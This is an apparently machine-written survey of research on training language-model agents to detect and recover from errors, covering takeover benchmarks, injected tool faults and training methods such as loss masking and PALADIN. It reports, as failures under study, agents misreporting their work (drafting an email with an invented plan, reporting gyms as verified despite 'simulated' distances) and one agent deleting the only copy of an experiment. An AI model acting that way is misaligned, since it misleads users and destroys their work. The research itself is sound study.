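# Training AI agents to detect and recover from errors in short episodes

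## Why agents need to recover from errors, and why this is taught in short episodes

A language-model agent is a program that pursues a goal by letting a large language model choose actions one at a time. The model might type a command, click a button or call a tool such as a search engine. Software around the model carries out the action and returns the result as text or a screenshot, and the model chooses again. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this software the harness and uses "agent" only for the part that makes the decisions.

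Agents now attempt long tasks. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) reports that a typical task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop work, takes more than 300 tool calls. Mistakes are almost certain in a task that long, and agents handle them badly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

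Researchers have therefore begun to train agents specifically to recover from errors. Training on whole tasks is slow and expensive, so they start the agent at or near a mistake and train it on the steps that follow.

### One mistake in a spreadsheet

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the March sales figures from an email into a workbook, add up the quarter and write a summary for the sales team. At step 6 the agent types the March figures into the February column. The spreadsheet program accepts them without showing an error. The agent computes totals and draws a chart, and doesn't come across the empty March column until step 23, while drafting the summary.

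An *episode* (or rollout) is one run like this, from the starting state until the agent stops or reaches its step limit. The *trajectory* is the record of what the agent saw, reasoned and did, in order. A *prefix* is the first part of a trajectory, such as steps 1 to 10. Researchers can give a model this prefix and have it continue from step 11. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. The *root-cause step* is the earliest uncorrected action that led to the failure, which here is step 6.

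Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to agents. A fault is a possible cause, an error is a deviation in the state of the work, and a failure is a breach of the task's requirements. The workbook contains an error from step 6 onwards, which becomes a failure if the wrong totals go out to the sales team.

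*Recovery* requires the agent to spot the empty column, restore the old February figures, put the March ones where they belong, redo the totals and the chart, and then finish the summary. An agent can correct the error and still fail to complete the recovery. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, explicit repair guidance on a set of customer-service tasks. The model corrected 26% of the errors but completed none of the recoveries.

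The agent chose the wrong column itself, so this is a *policy-induced error*. Researchers can also plant errors, called *injected faults*, by making the spreadsheet tool time out or return garbled data, or by writing a false step into the history. *PALADIN* (2025), for example, builds its training data by inserting tool failures into recorded trajectories. Injecting a fault takes little effort, and the researcher knows exactly where the error is.

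Injected errors may not resemble the ones agents make. Many are easy to notice because they produce an error message or leave out a confirmation, as Dokme and colleagues point out. But an agent that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a success message. The mix of error types also differs. Hu and colleagues traced 19.1% of 619 failures by six desktop agents to execution slips such as a bad click. They estimate the share at 71.2% in GUI-Reflection, an earlier training set with injected errors.

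### The arithmetic of long tasks

The simplest model of a long task treats each step as independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out this model: if an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, the probability of success falls below one half at step 69.

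Recovery needs one more term. Let e be the chance, at each step, of a slip that would sink the task if it stayed in place. Let r be the share of such slips that the agent repairs, and n the number of steps. A step then does lasting damage with probability e(1 − r), and the whole task succeeds with probability

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

With a 1% chance of a fatal slip per step, the results are:

| Share of slips repaired (r) | Success on a 200-step task | Task length at which success drops below one half |
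|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 37% | 139 steps |
| 80% | 67% | 347 steps |

If an agent's error rate is one in a hundred, repairing four out of five errors has the same effect as cutting the rate to one in five hundred. Recovery training is therefore useful when the last few errors are hard to prevent, because the agent can get the same benefit by fixing most of them.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and equally repairable, and that repairs take no extra steps. None of these assumptions holds exactly. Errors tend to follow errors, as discussed later for long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted one set of research-engineering tasks well. Ord later revised this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the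 rate probably falls as a task proceeds. Repairability also varies, and *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports that recovery within three further checks dropped from 84.4% to 69.6% when the workload grew about sixteenfold. Chen and colleagues treat independent compounding as a useful null model, which seems the right way to treat the table above.

Records of real runs support this, though the evidence is noisy. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 727 runs that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they repaired every error, 18.0% where they repaired only some, and 20.6% where they repaired none. It makes sense that partial repair helped so little, since one unrepaired error can be enough to fail the task. The comparison can't show how much of the gap repair caused, because agents probably repair more errors and complete more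 tasks when the tasks are easy. Many of the recorded errors were also not fatal, since about a fifth of the runs with no repair succeeded.

### Avoiding an error and recovering from it

An agent can raise its success rate by making fewer errors (lowering e) or by recovering from more of them (raising r), and these are different skills. Checking the column header before typing can prevent an error in a workbook, while recovery requires knowing what to do when the February data is already gone. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) sorts successful runs on 36 command-line tasks into proactive ones, where the agent anticipated the pitfall, and reactive ones, where the agent repaired an error after it happened. Between 39% and 44% of the successes were reactive, depending on how the agent had been trained.

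In one experiment, helping an agent recover from a bad action raised its success rate almost as much as preventing the action. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an egg. ALFWorld includes an oracle, a program that sees the full state and can compute the shortest way to finish from any point. The researchers took 72 failed runs of a small open model and found the first action in each that lengthened the remaining route or made the task impossible. When they replayed the runs without help, 8% succeeded. Replacing the bad action with the oracle's choice raised success to 59%. Leaving the bad action in and using the oracle's choices for the next two turns raised it to 58%.

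In this setting, two good moves after the mistake worked nearly as well as never making it. But the oracle knew the full state, so the experiment shows only that recovery was possible, not that the agent could find the way back itself. Mistakes in household chores are also usually easy to undo, since an agent that walks to the wrong cupboard can usually walk back.

Other mistakes cannot be undone. Dokme and colleagues collected 129 states that agents had reached through their own errors and checked whether any permitted sequence of actions could undo the damage. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved from the environment's code that 15 had none, and could not settle the remaining 57. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted a large directory holding the only copy of a long experiment. Recovery skills cannot help in such a case, so an agent trained only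 to recover from errors would still need to learn caution before irreversible steps.

### Two kinds of training, and what they leave out

Two training methods are common in this field. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers adjust the model's parameters to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in recorded trajectories more probable given what came before it. In *reinforcement learning* with a success check, the model attempts tasks itself. A program called a verifier checks the final state, for instance by comparing the workbook's cells with the correct values, and returns a reward, often just 1 or 0. Training then makes the actions in rewarded episodes more likely.

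A common variant of reinforcement learning, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), runs a group of episodes from the same starting point and scores each against the others. The score, called the advantage, is the episode's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Fine-tuning teaches little recovery because people choose demonstrations that went well. Hu and colleagues compared seven earlier training sets for agents that operate computers and phones. Four contained only flawless trajectories, and just one included corrections, each directly after a single injected error. *Recova* (2026) reports the same gap in robotics, where most of the data show successful runs from standard starting positions. A model trained this way has seen many intact workbooks at step 10 but may never have seen one with the February figures overwritten. Specialists in imitation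 learning call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift, and they address it with DAgger, a method that collects expert advice on the learner's own mistakes.

More demonstrations of successful runs do not close the gap. Hu and colleagues trained one model on recovery trajectories and another on successful runs from the same workflows, using the same number of tokens for each. The untrained model recognised 19.9% of the errors it inherited. Training on successful runs raised this to 23.6%, and training on recovery trajectories raised it to 35.2%. Agents' successful runs include some repairs, as the reactive successes above show, but only of mistakes the agent could already fix.

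In reinforcement learning the model makes its own mistakes, so it has errors to learn to recover from. But the reward arrives only once, at the end. Chen and colleagues explain that this signal gets sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer, and that spreading it evenly over the steps credits and blames the wrong ones. If the agent overwrites February's data, repairs it and then gets the summary wrong, the verifier returns 0 and training discourages the repair along with everything else. When every episode in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

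Reinforcement learning also can't reward the right action until the model happens to try it. He and colleagues measured how rarely that happens after on-policy distillation, a training method in which a better-informed teacher grades the model's own output token by token. At turns where the model had been making a mistake, the training cut the median probability of the mistaken action from 0.999 to below 0.00001. But the probability of the correct action stayed under 1% at every one of these turns, so a group of eight episodes would have less than an 8% chance of including it.

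Waiting for errors to occur also takes many steps. Suppose the wrong-column slip happens in one run out of fifty and each run takes 200 steps. Collecting sixteen examples of what the agent does next would take about 800 runs, or 160,000 steps. If the researchers instead save the state after the first slip, finding it takes about 10,000 steps, and sixteen fresh attempts of 40 steps each add only 640.

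### The common recipe

In most of the methods, researchers obtain a state that contains an error, let a model continue from it, check the result and train on the continuation.

For the workbook, researchers would start with a failed episode and rebuild the situation just after step 6 or some way beyond it. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents that work through a command line, saves a snapshot of the whole virtual machine. Hu and colleagues replay the recorded actions from the start, which reproduces the same state once they have switched off automatic updates and other sources of randomness. The model in training or a stronger teacher then continues with the faulty history in its context, and it may get a hint about what went wrong. The verifier checks the finished workbook. Researchers keep only the continuations that pass for fine-tuning, but they also keep the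 failures for reinforcement learning, because GRPO learns from the contrast within a group.

Whether the hint stays in the training examples affects what the model learns. Hu and colleagues delete it, so the model must learn to notice the error unprompted. Xie and colleagues remove their detailed instructions but keep a short recovery prompt, so the model has less to detect for itself.

Fine-tuning on such examples has an obvious danger. The trajectory contains the mistake, and ordinary fine-tuning would make every recorded token more probable, including the ones that put March's figures into February's column. *Loss masking* prevents this. The loss is the quantity that training pushes down, and masking leaves the erroneous prefix out of it. In a slightly simplified form of the version that Xie and colleagues use, the loss for one example is

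−Σ log π(yₜ | x, h, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the task instruction together with the recovery prompt, h is the history of the failed attempt, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the recovery. The policy π gives the probability of each token in light of everything before it. The history h stands to the right of the bar, so the model reads it as context, but the sum runs only over the recovery. The model therefore learns "given a workbook in this condition, restore February", and gets no push towards damaging February in the first place.

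### Two meanings of "short"

An episode can be short because the task is short. GUI-Reflection's trajectories average 3.8 steps, and correcting a wrong line in a maths solution is also a short task. In both cases, the mistake is close by and the model has little history to search.

In the other sense of a short episode, the task is long but the agent practices only a brief continuation from some point within it. In chores that allow up to 30 turns, He and colleagues train on the few turns that follow a mistake. In the data of Xie and colleagues, 87.8% of the recoveries finish within 32 turns of the takeover, not counting the turns already spent on the failed attempt. Brief continuations suit many errors. Duan and colleagues found that when agents repaired a mistake unaided, the median repair was complete two steps after the error on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though the slowest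 took 78.

In the failures that Hu and colleagues labelled, the error came to light a median of 17 steps after the root cause. A model trained only on four-step tasks has never had to trace an error, such as an empty March column, back that far. An episode with a long prefix and a brief continuation can still require this.

Short continuations are hard to check. A verifier that inspects the finished task can judge a continuation only if the model runs to the end, and after an early mistake that may be most of the task. Stopping sooner saves steps but requires another way to judge whether the repair is working. He et al. use a larger model to name the right action at each of the next few turns, but it can be wrong in ways that a check of the finished task would catch.

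## How error detection and recovery are measured

An agent's success rate on whole tasks is a poor measure of how well it recovers from errors, because avoiding errors also raises the rate. Dokme and colleagues point out that agents make different errors at different times in ordinary runs, so researchers can compare recoveries fairly only if every agent faces the same error from the same state.

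### The takeover test

In a takeover test, researchers rebuild a moment from a failed run, at or after the mistake, and let an agent carry on from there. Two benchmarks for desktop agents work this way: GUI-RobustEval, from *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* by Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), and CUA-Recovery-Test, from Hu and colleagues. Both groups also train models on such states, with methods called RoTS and ReRail. The results in this section are for agents without that training.

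The researchers start with a recorded run that failed, such as the spreadsheet run in which the agent typed March's figures into February's column at step 6. They then look for the root-cause step. Hu and colleagues find it by comparing the run with the correct values for every stage of the task, and people check the result. Bu and colleagues have experts read the failed runs.

If the agent made unrelated mistakes before step 6, experts repair them so the history contains a single error. The researchers then reset the computer to the task's starting snapshot and replay the recorded actions through the root-cause step and a chosen number of steps after it, called the *takeover depth*. At depth 0, the agent takes control right after the March figures go into the wrong column. At depth 10, it takes control after step 16, when the totals may already include the misplaced figures. The researchers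 keep a case only if the replayed state matches the recording.

The agent that takes over receives the task and the history so far, in the format it normally uses for its own work. Nobody tells it that anything is wrong. It works until it stops or runs out of steps.

Takeover depth measures how much of the faulty run the agent inherits. The *error delay* is the number of steps between the root cause and the first visible sign of the error. In the spreadsheet run the delay is 17 steps, because the empty March column first comes up at step 23. An agent that takes over at depth 10 has to find an error that stayed hidden for another seven steps in the original run. Hu and colleagues exclude takeovers later than the first visible sign, so their agents rarely start with the error already visible.

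### What the scores count

Both benchmarks report an awareness rate, the share of takeovers in which the agent recognises a problem in the work it inherited. A language model judges this from the agent's reasoning. In GUI-RobustEval the judge reads only the first thought after the takeover, while in CUA-Recovery-Test it reads the first three reasoning segments and is told what the error was. Any expressed suspicion about the earlier work counts, even if the agent doesn't name the error, and so does a decision to re-check that work because something seems wrong.

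These rules can count an agent as aware when it missed the error, or as unaware when it noticed it. An agent that wonders whether it opened the right email counts as aware, even if it never looks at the February column. The rules also count an agent as unaware if it spots the empty March column on its tenth step or fixes the column without comment. An agent that distrusted every history would score 100%, so a complete test would also need to have agents take over histories without errors, to count false alarms.

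Bu and colleagues compared their judge's decisions with people's on 200 samples and found 96% to 97% agreement. The judge evidently applies its rule reliably, but the rule covers only the agent's first thought. Hu and colleagues checked their judge of task completion against people but report no such check for awareness.

Post-error success is the share of takeovers in which the agent goes on to complete the task. Bu and colleagues average it over three runs. Hu and colleagues report Pass@3, which they define as success in at least one of three runs. They also give partial credit through a rubric, a list of criteria that the work must meet:

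rubric score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the work meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Suppose the workbook has five equally weighted criteria: February's old figures are restored, March's are in place, and the totals, the chart and the summary are correct. An agent that does everything except restore the February figures on the data sheet might score 80% on the rubric and still fail the task. Partial credit can also come from work the error didn't affect, so a high rubric score is weak evidence that the agent repaired the error.

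None of these scores measures the resources a repair uses or whether it breaks something else. Dokme and colleagues therefore separately record whether the agent corrected the error, whether the correction had side effects, whether the agent told the user, and how many resources the recovery used. Telling the user matters most when the agent can't undo the mistake, as with a message it has already sent.

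### How often agents notice and repair inherited errors

GUI-RobustEval contains 1,216 cases built from the failures of 12 agents on OSWorld, a desktop-task benchmark. It covers 11 error types and takeover depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Success rates fell as the takeover moved later. Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the strongest agents tested, completed 55.1% of tasks at depth 0 and 33.5% at depth 5. OpenCUA-32B, an open model, fell from 45.5% to 25.9%.

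Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in two ways. When they explain how they built the benchmark, they say the replay always includes the root-cause step, so a depth-0 agent starts just after the error. When they describe the experiments, they say depth 0 replays only a verified-correct prefix, so the agent starts just before the error and may never make it. If the second description is right, the depth-0 scores measure ordinary ability, and only the other depths measure recovery. Scores from depth 1 to depth 5 measure recovery under either description, and they fell from 46.1% to 33.5% for Qwen3-VL-Plus and from 37.2% to 25.9% for OpenCUA-32B.

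The kind of error mattered as much as the depth. Agents completed 43.1% of tasks after clicking the wrong button or menu item and 45.4% after a typing error, but only 16.7% after misunderstanding the task and 12.7% after working on the wrong file, cell range or slide, as in the spreadsheet example. An agent can usually see that nothing happened when it misses a button, but when it fills in the wrong column, the result looks the way it expected.

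CUA-Recovery-Test covers much longer delays. Hu and colleagues joined tasks from MyPCBench, a simulated personal computer with 17 applications, so that the result of one task became an input to the next. Six agents produced 619 failed runs on 100 of these combined tasks, and the researchers turned those runs into 2,250 takeover states at depths of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Planning and perception accounted for 57.3% of the root causes. In one case, the agent counted ten trophy categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. In another, it misread an idle terminal as busy and waited 96 times in a row. The median error delay was 17 steps, and in 60.0% of the runs where the error surfaced, it surfaced only at the final step.

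Each agent started from states in its own failed attempts. The table shows each agent's lowest and highest results across the six depths, next to its success on ordinary MyPCBench tasks from a clean start.

| Agent | Clean-start Pass@3 | Awareness after takeover | Pass@3 after takeover | Rubric score after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% | 54.9–68.5% |
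| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0.0–7.7% | 24.0–48.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% | 33.1–41.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% | 16.1–27.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0.0–1.2% | 2.1–8.4% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0.0–0.9% | 3.4–6.0% |

The best Pass@3 was 25.5%, from GPT 5.5 at depth 20. The gap between 85.0% and 25.5% does not isolate the effect of an error, because the clean-start tasks are shorter and the takeover states come only from tasks that the agent had already failed once. The awareness column is more informative. Kimi-K3 solved 13 times as many clean-start tasks as OpenCUA-72B but usually detected a smaller share of its own errors.

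Agents also succeeded only slightly more often when they noticed the error. Hu and colleagues split the runs by whether the agent had shown awareness of the error. Averaged over the six agents, aware runs succeeded 15.6% of the time and unaware runs 12.2%. Every agent did better in its aware runs, by 0.4 to 6.3 percentage points. Agents often identified a problem but then left the damaged data as it was, or repaired only some of the consequences. The gap may also be narrow partly because the three-segment rule counts a run as unaware if the agent noticed the error later, even if the agent then fixed it.

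These single-run rates are hard to reconcile with the Pass@3 figures. One agent passed 34.7% of its aware runs and 31.1% of its unaware ones. If Pass@3 means success in at least one of three runs, it can't be lower than the single-run rate, yet no Pass@3 in the study exceeds 25.5%. A program checked the single runs and a somewhat strict language model judged Pass@3, which may explain part of the difference. One passage in the paper treats Pass@3 as success in all three runs, which would also explain it. The comparison of aware and unaware runs uses the same checker for both, so it doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

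### Why awareness can rise while recovery falls

As an error spreads through a task, its effects become easier to see and harder to undo. In the spreadsheet, an agent that takes over late might see a quarterly total that is obviously too low. But it would then have to trace that total to the overwritten column and redo everything that depends on it.

The agents in CUA-Recovery-Test kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, so at depth 25 they could no longer see the mistake being made. Between depths 20 and 25, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, while its Pass@3 fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Claude Opus 4.8's awareness rose from 18.8% to 27.3%, and its Pass@3 fell from 7.7% to zero.

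Some errors become permanent before recovery begins. In one test case, a user asked GPT 5.5 to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. The agent never opened the document and drafted an email with an invented plan, collaborators and deadline. An agent that took over immediately could delete the draft, but a few steps later the email had already been sent.

The evidence for this pattern is weak. Awareness fell for Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B over the same interval. GPT 5.5 failed so rarely that it yielded only 69 takeover states across all six depths, and Claude Opus 4.8 yielded 139, so a few cases can change their scores substantially. The number of states also falls from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25, because most errors had surfaced, or the run had ended, before then. The errors that remain at later depths are well hidden and may be harder to repair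 at any depth.

### Separating recovery from general ability

A capable agent will complete more takeovers simply because it is better at the rest of the task. Bu and colleagues tested GPT 5.1 alone and GPT 5.1 paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that turns its plans into precise clicks. Awareness was almost the same, at 33.9% alone and 34.6% for the pair, but at depth 5 GPT 5.1 alone succeeded in 11.2% of cases and the pair in 29.1%. Bu and colleagues conclude that the pair converts the same awareness into better recovery actions. But the pair also led at depth 0, by 55.8% to 23.4%, so much of its advantage at depth 5 may come from more accurate clicking in general.

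One way to separate recovery from general ability is to compare each model with itself. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) runs a model on the same task with and without an injected fault, and counts the model as recovered only if every recorded field of the final state matches its own fault-free run. A model that can't do the task is therefore not penalized for failing it after a fault, but a model can also count as recovered by reaching the same wrong answer as before. The results are noisy because two fault-free runs of the same model may end differently. The method also suits injected faults better than policy-induced errors, which have no matching run with only the error removed.

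Another approach is to compare how models rank at recovering from errors with how they rank on the same tasks from a clean start. In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), Letta, a company that builds agents, had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. It then gave five stronger models the environments and action histories from the failed runs. They succeeded on average 11.2% of the time, compared with 26.3% on the original tasks from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet dropped from first place to third, while GPT-5, which had solved only 20.2% of the original tasks, moved up to first.

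The average may have fallen partly because the tasks were harder, since Letta discarded the ones that gpt-4o-mini could solve. Harder tasks are less likely to explain the change in the models' ranking. The conference version, *Recovery-Bench*, concludes that resilience to a polluted context is a distinct measure of performance. The change in ranking supports this, but it involves five models from 2025, which is not enough evidence for Letta's stronger claim that recovery is unrelated to ordinary problem-solving. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that the two are loosely related. GPT 5.5 led both from a clean start and after takeovers, while Claude Opus 4.8 was second from a clean start and well behind Kimi-K3 after takeovers.

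### How much recovery could add

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many more tasks agents would finish if they could undo their mistakes perfectly, using 83 failed OSWorld runs by EvoCUA-32B. A separate model marked the step where each run first went wrong. The researchers rebuilt an earlier state by replaying the recorded actions, and let the agent try again five times. They compared four starting points: the beginning of the task, the step just before the error, a random earlier step, and a step that a model recommended.

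All three later starting points beat a complete restart. The advantage was largest when the agent had one or two attempts and shrank with more attempts, because repeated restarts also succeed eventually. So a perfect undo makes each retry more likely to succeed, at least for one agent on tasks it had failed once. The experiment is weaker evidence about recovery in practice, because another model found the error and the replay did all the repairs.

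Bang and colleagues then tested whether agents can restore an earlier state themselves. They took successful runs and had a copy of the agent deliberately go off course for one or more steps. They counted a recovery if the screen matched the earlier state and replaying the remaining original actions from there completed the task. Without instructions to go back, EvoCUA-32B succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Telling agents to return to the earlier state raised success by an average of 17.86 points across models, so agents had some ability to recover that they weren't using without the instruction.

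This test counts a recovery only if the agent returns to the earlier screen. An agent that repairs the February column and moves on fails, even though it has recovered in the ordinary sense. This probably explains why Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state in 27.0% of cases when it had two steps to do so, but in only 6.4% when it had ten. With more steps, the agent may have carried on with the task instead.

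When Bang and colleagues added an error detector and a recovery stage to several agents, the gains in complete runs were modest. Qwen3.5-9B's success on OSWorld rose from 39.4% to 44.3% in the best of four set-ups, and by 2.1 points on average. EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which were poor at restoring states, did slightly worse, though neither drop was larger than the variation between baseline runs.

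The highest achievable score on any recovery measure is also unknown, because some states are beyond repair. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that no agent was observed recovering from the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests directly whether a state can be repaired. It replays coding runs to successive points, applies a known correct repair at each one and reruns the task's tests. However, two reasonable definitions of a repair gave very different results.

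### Detection and repair in complete failed runs

Takeover tests begin at a point that researchers chose, whereas Wang and colleagues read 95 complete failed runs by teams of cooperating agents and traced each failure from its origin to the end. In 29 runs (31%), an agent or a checking tool flagged a problem. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. None fully removed the bad state, and four removed part of it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

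In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

The finding that no response removed the bad state is weaker than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and recorded the earliest fault in each whose effects reached the final failure. A fault that the agent had fully repaired would not have qualified, and the same runs did contain other errors that agents had repaired. The figures on detection and ignored evidence are more useful, though they also describe only failed runs and rest on annotation by a language model without a human check of agreement. In the 88 runs that had an existing human label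 for the fault's origin, the model's choice fell within one step of that label 59% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also judged that rewinding the agent to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a rewound agent would have repeated it. This limits what even a perfect undo could achieve, although they reached these figures by reading the runs and did not rerun any agent.

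### Inheriting a mistake and making one

In a takeover test, the agent continues from a mistake it didn't make. It reads an edited history in which experts have fixed the unrelated errors. In CUA-Recovery-Test, it gets up to 100 new steps, and the first message it receives is an instruction to inspect the logs and the current screenshot. The instruction doesn't mention an error, but it may prompt the agent to look back when it would not have done so in the middle of its own work.

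The source of the mistakes also varies. Hu and colleagues test each agent on its own failures. GUI-RobustEval mixes failures from 12 agents and converts them into each tested agent's format. Bu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that the decline with depth remains valid for any one agent, because the conversion is the same at every depth. Comparisons between agents are less reliable. All the mistakes in Recovery-Bench come from a weaker model, whose errors may be easier to recognise than a strong model's own.

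In Letta's tests, models did worse when they took over a damaged environment than when they started clean. They did worse still when they also received a summary of the earlier actions, and worst when they received the full list. The full record gives an agent the most information about what went wrong, but it also contains the most faulty reasoning and wrong turns that could mislead it. A drop in a takeover test therefore combines the difficulty of repairing the damage with the effect of reading a misleading history.

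Takeover tests also leave out errors that agents catch themselves, because the root cause of a failed run is by definition an error the agent didn't undo. Dokme and colleagues reduce this bias by drawing errors from successful attempts as well as failed ones.

Finally, a prefix with exactly one error is simpler than most real work. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault contributing to the failure in 26 of their 95 runs. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call several tools at once, has a harder level with either several errors at once or an early error that has spread through later rounds. Its easier level confines the error to the previous round of tool calls.

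## Training with injected tool and environment faults

Researchers can deliberately introduce a fault into a task that would otherwise have gone well, then train the agent on what to do next, rather than wait for it to fail on its own. They usually introduce the fault in a tool call, because the harness already passes every call and result between the agent and the tool and can alter either.

Untrained agents cope badly with such faults. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on ten groups of customer-service and function-calling tasks, first with working tools and then with faulty ones. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task group, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

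### How a fault gets into an episode

The injector is the part of the harness that causes the fault. It can block a call and return an error message, or let the call run and change the result before the agent reads it.

| Fault | What the injector does | What the agent sees | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Blocks the call | A message that the request timed out | Wait and repeat the call |
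| Renamed parameter | Rejects the call | An unknown-argument error | Correct the argument |
| Missing tool | Takes the tool off the list | A notice that the tool is unavailable | Use another tool or tell the user |
| Malformed output | Returns broken text instead of the result | Data that breaks off halfway | Ask again |
| Wrong data | Runs the call and alters the result | A normal-looking result | Compare it with what is already known |
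| Changed state | Alters a file, database or screen | For example, a locked database | Inspect the state, then repair it or work around it |

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan creates wrong data by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. The result keeps its type and layout, so an agent can detect the error only from the content.

Many injectors do not change the environment itself. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) argues against test beds that imitate files with simple data structures and return canned error messages. It calls for faults from a real system, such as a locked database or a file that the operating system will not open.

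An injector also needs a rule for when the fault clears. If faults are purely random, an agent that retries blindly looks competent whenever the fault clears. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues therefore decide in advance what each training episode requires. In some episodes the original tool will work if the agent tries again, and in others the agent has to switch to a different tool. In the rest, no tool will work, and the agent should stop and hand the task over. Each call to a tool that isn't blocked also has a 40% chance of a random fault, up to five such faults per episode.

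Fine-tuning requires written examples of repairs, which usually come from a stronger model that can see what went wrong. Reinforcement learning doesn't require them, because the model being trained tries its own repairs.

Tool faults make fine-tuning simpler in one respect, because when a tool times out, the agent's call was still correct and the model can safely learn to make it. Loss masking matters when the injected error is a wrong action by the agent.

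### A tool call from fault to repair

Suppose the agent that fills in the quarterly workbook gets its sales figures from a company database. In the recorded run, it calls `get_sales(month="March")`, receives 41,200 and continues. To make a training example, researchers cut the recording right after the call and replace the result with the error "unknown argument 'month', expected 'period'".

A teacher model then receives the task, the tool descriptions, the shortened recording and the error. It writes a sentence explaining that the database expects a different parameter, then makes a new call, `get_sales(period="2026-03")`. A simulator returns 41,200, and the teacher continues until the workbook is finished. The model in training reads everything up to and including the error as context, and learns to produce the explanation, the repaired call and the remaining steps.

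The same recording can produce other examples. If the injector returns a timeout, the right repair is to wait and send the original call again. If it returns 14,200 with no error message, the agent has to notice that the March figure is far below those for the other months and check it. But if nothing in the history contradicts 14,200, the model can't learn to detect the fault from this example and can only learn to doubt results at random.

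### PALADIN

Vuddanti and colleagues applied this recipe on a large scale in *PALADIN*. They started from ToolBench, a collection of recorded runs in which models call web services, and sorted failures into seven classes from an earlier taxonomy called ToolScan:

- a tool that doesn't exist
- missing or invalid arguments
- a failed call
- incomplete output
- invalid output
- faulty reasoning between calls
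- failures that recur while the agent is handling an earlier one

They also compiled a dictionary of more than 55 specific failures, each with a recommended response. After an internal server error, for instance, the agent should retry with growing delays and give up after three or four attempts. If a request is refused because the agent lacks permission, it should stop and report the problem. Several of the seven classes describe mistakes by the agent, but the dictionary entries printed in the paper are mostly failures of web services.

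A program finds the first error in each trace and cuts the trace there. GPT-5, acting as the teacher, then uses the dictionary to write a continuation of several turns. It tags corrective steps with "Recovery:" and ends with either an answer or an explanation of why the task can't be done. This produces about 50,000 trajectories, four fifths of which contain a failure. The rest are clean runs that preserve ordinary skill with tools.

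Training minimises

L = L_SFT + λ L_rec

where L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss over successful trajectories, L_rec is the same loss restricted to the tokens that follow a "Recovery:" tag, and λ sets how much extra weight those tokens get. The tags may not always be reliable. In the sample trace that Vuddanti and colleagues print, the step with the tag follows a tool response whose error field is empty and which seems to contain ordinary profile data.

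PALADIN also uses retrieval at run time to help the trained agent recover. When a tool returns an error, the system looks up the most similar failure in the dictionary and applies the matching recovery action. The lookup only works when there is an error to match.

### What training adds and what retrieval adds

The main test, PaladinEval, consists of ToolBench tasks with one injected failure each, mixed with some tasks without failures. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of failures from which the agent recovered, followed by the percentage of tasks it completed.

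| Model | No training | Trained on successful runs | Recovery training, no retrieval | CRITIC | Recovery training and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 / 23.6 | 32.8 / 57.4 | 61.4 / 57.3 | 76.3 / 72.8 | 89.7 / 78.4 |
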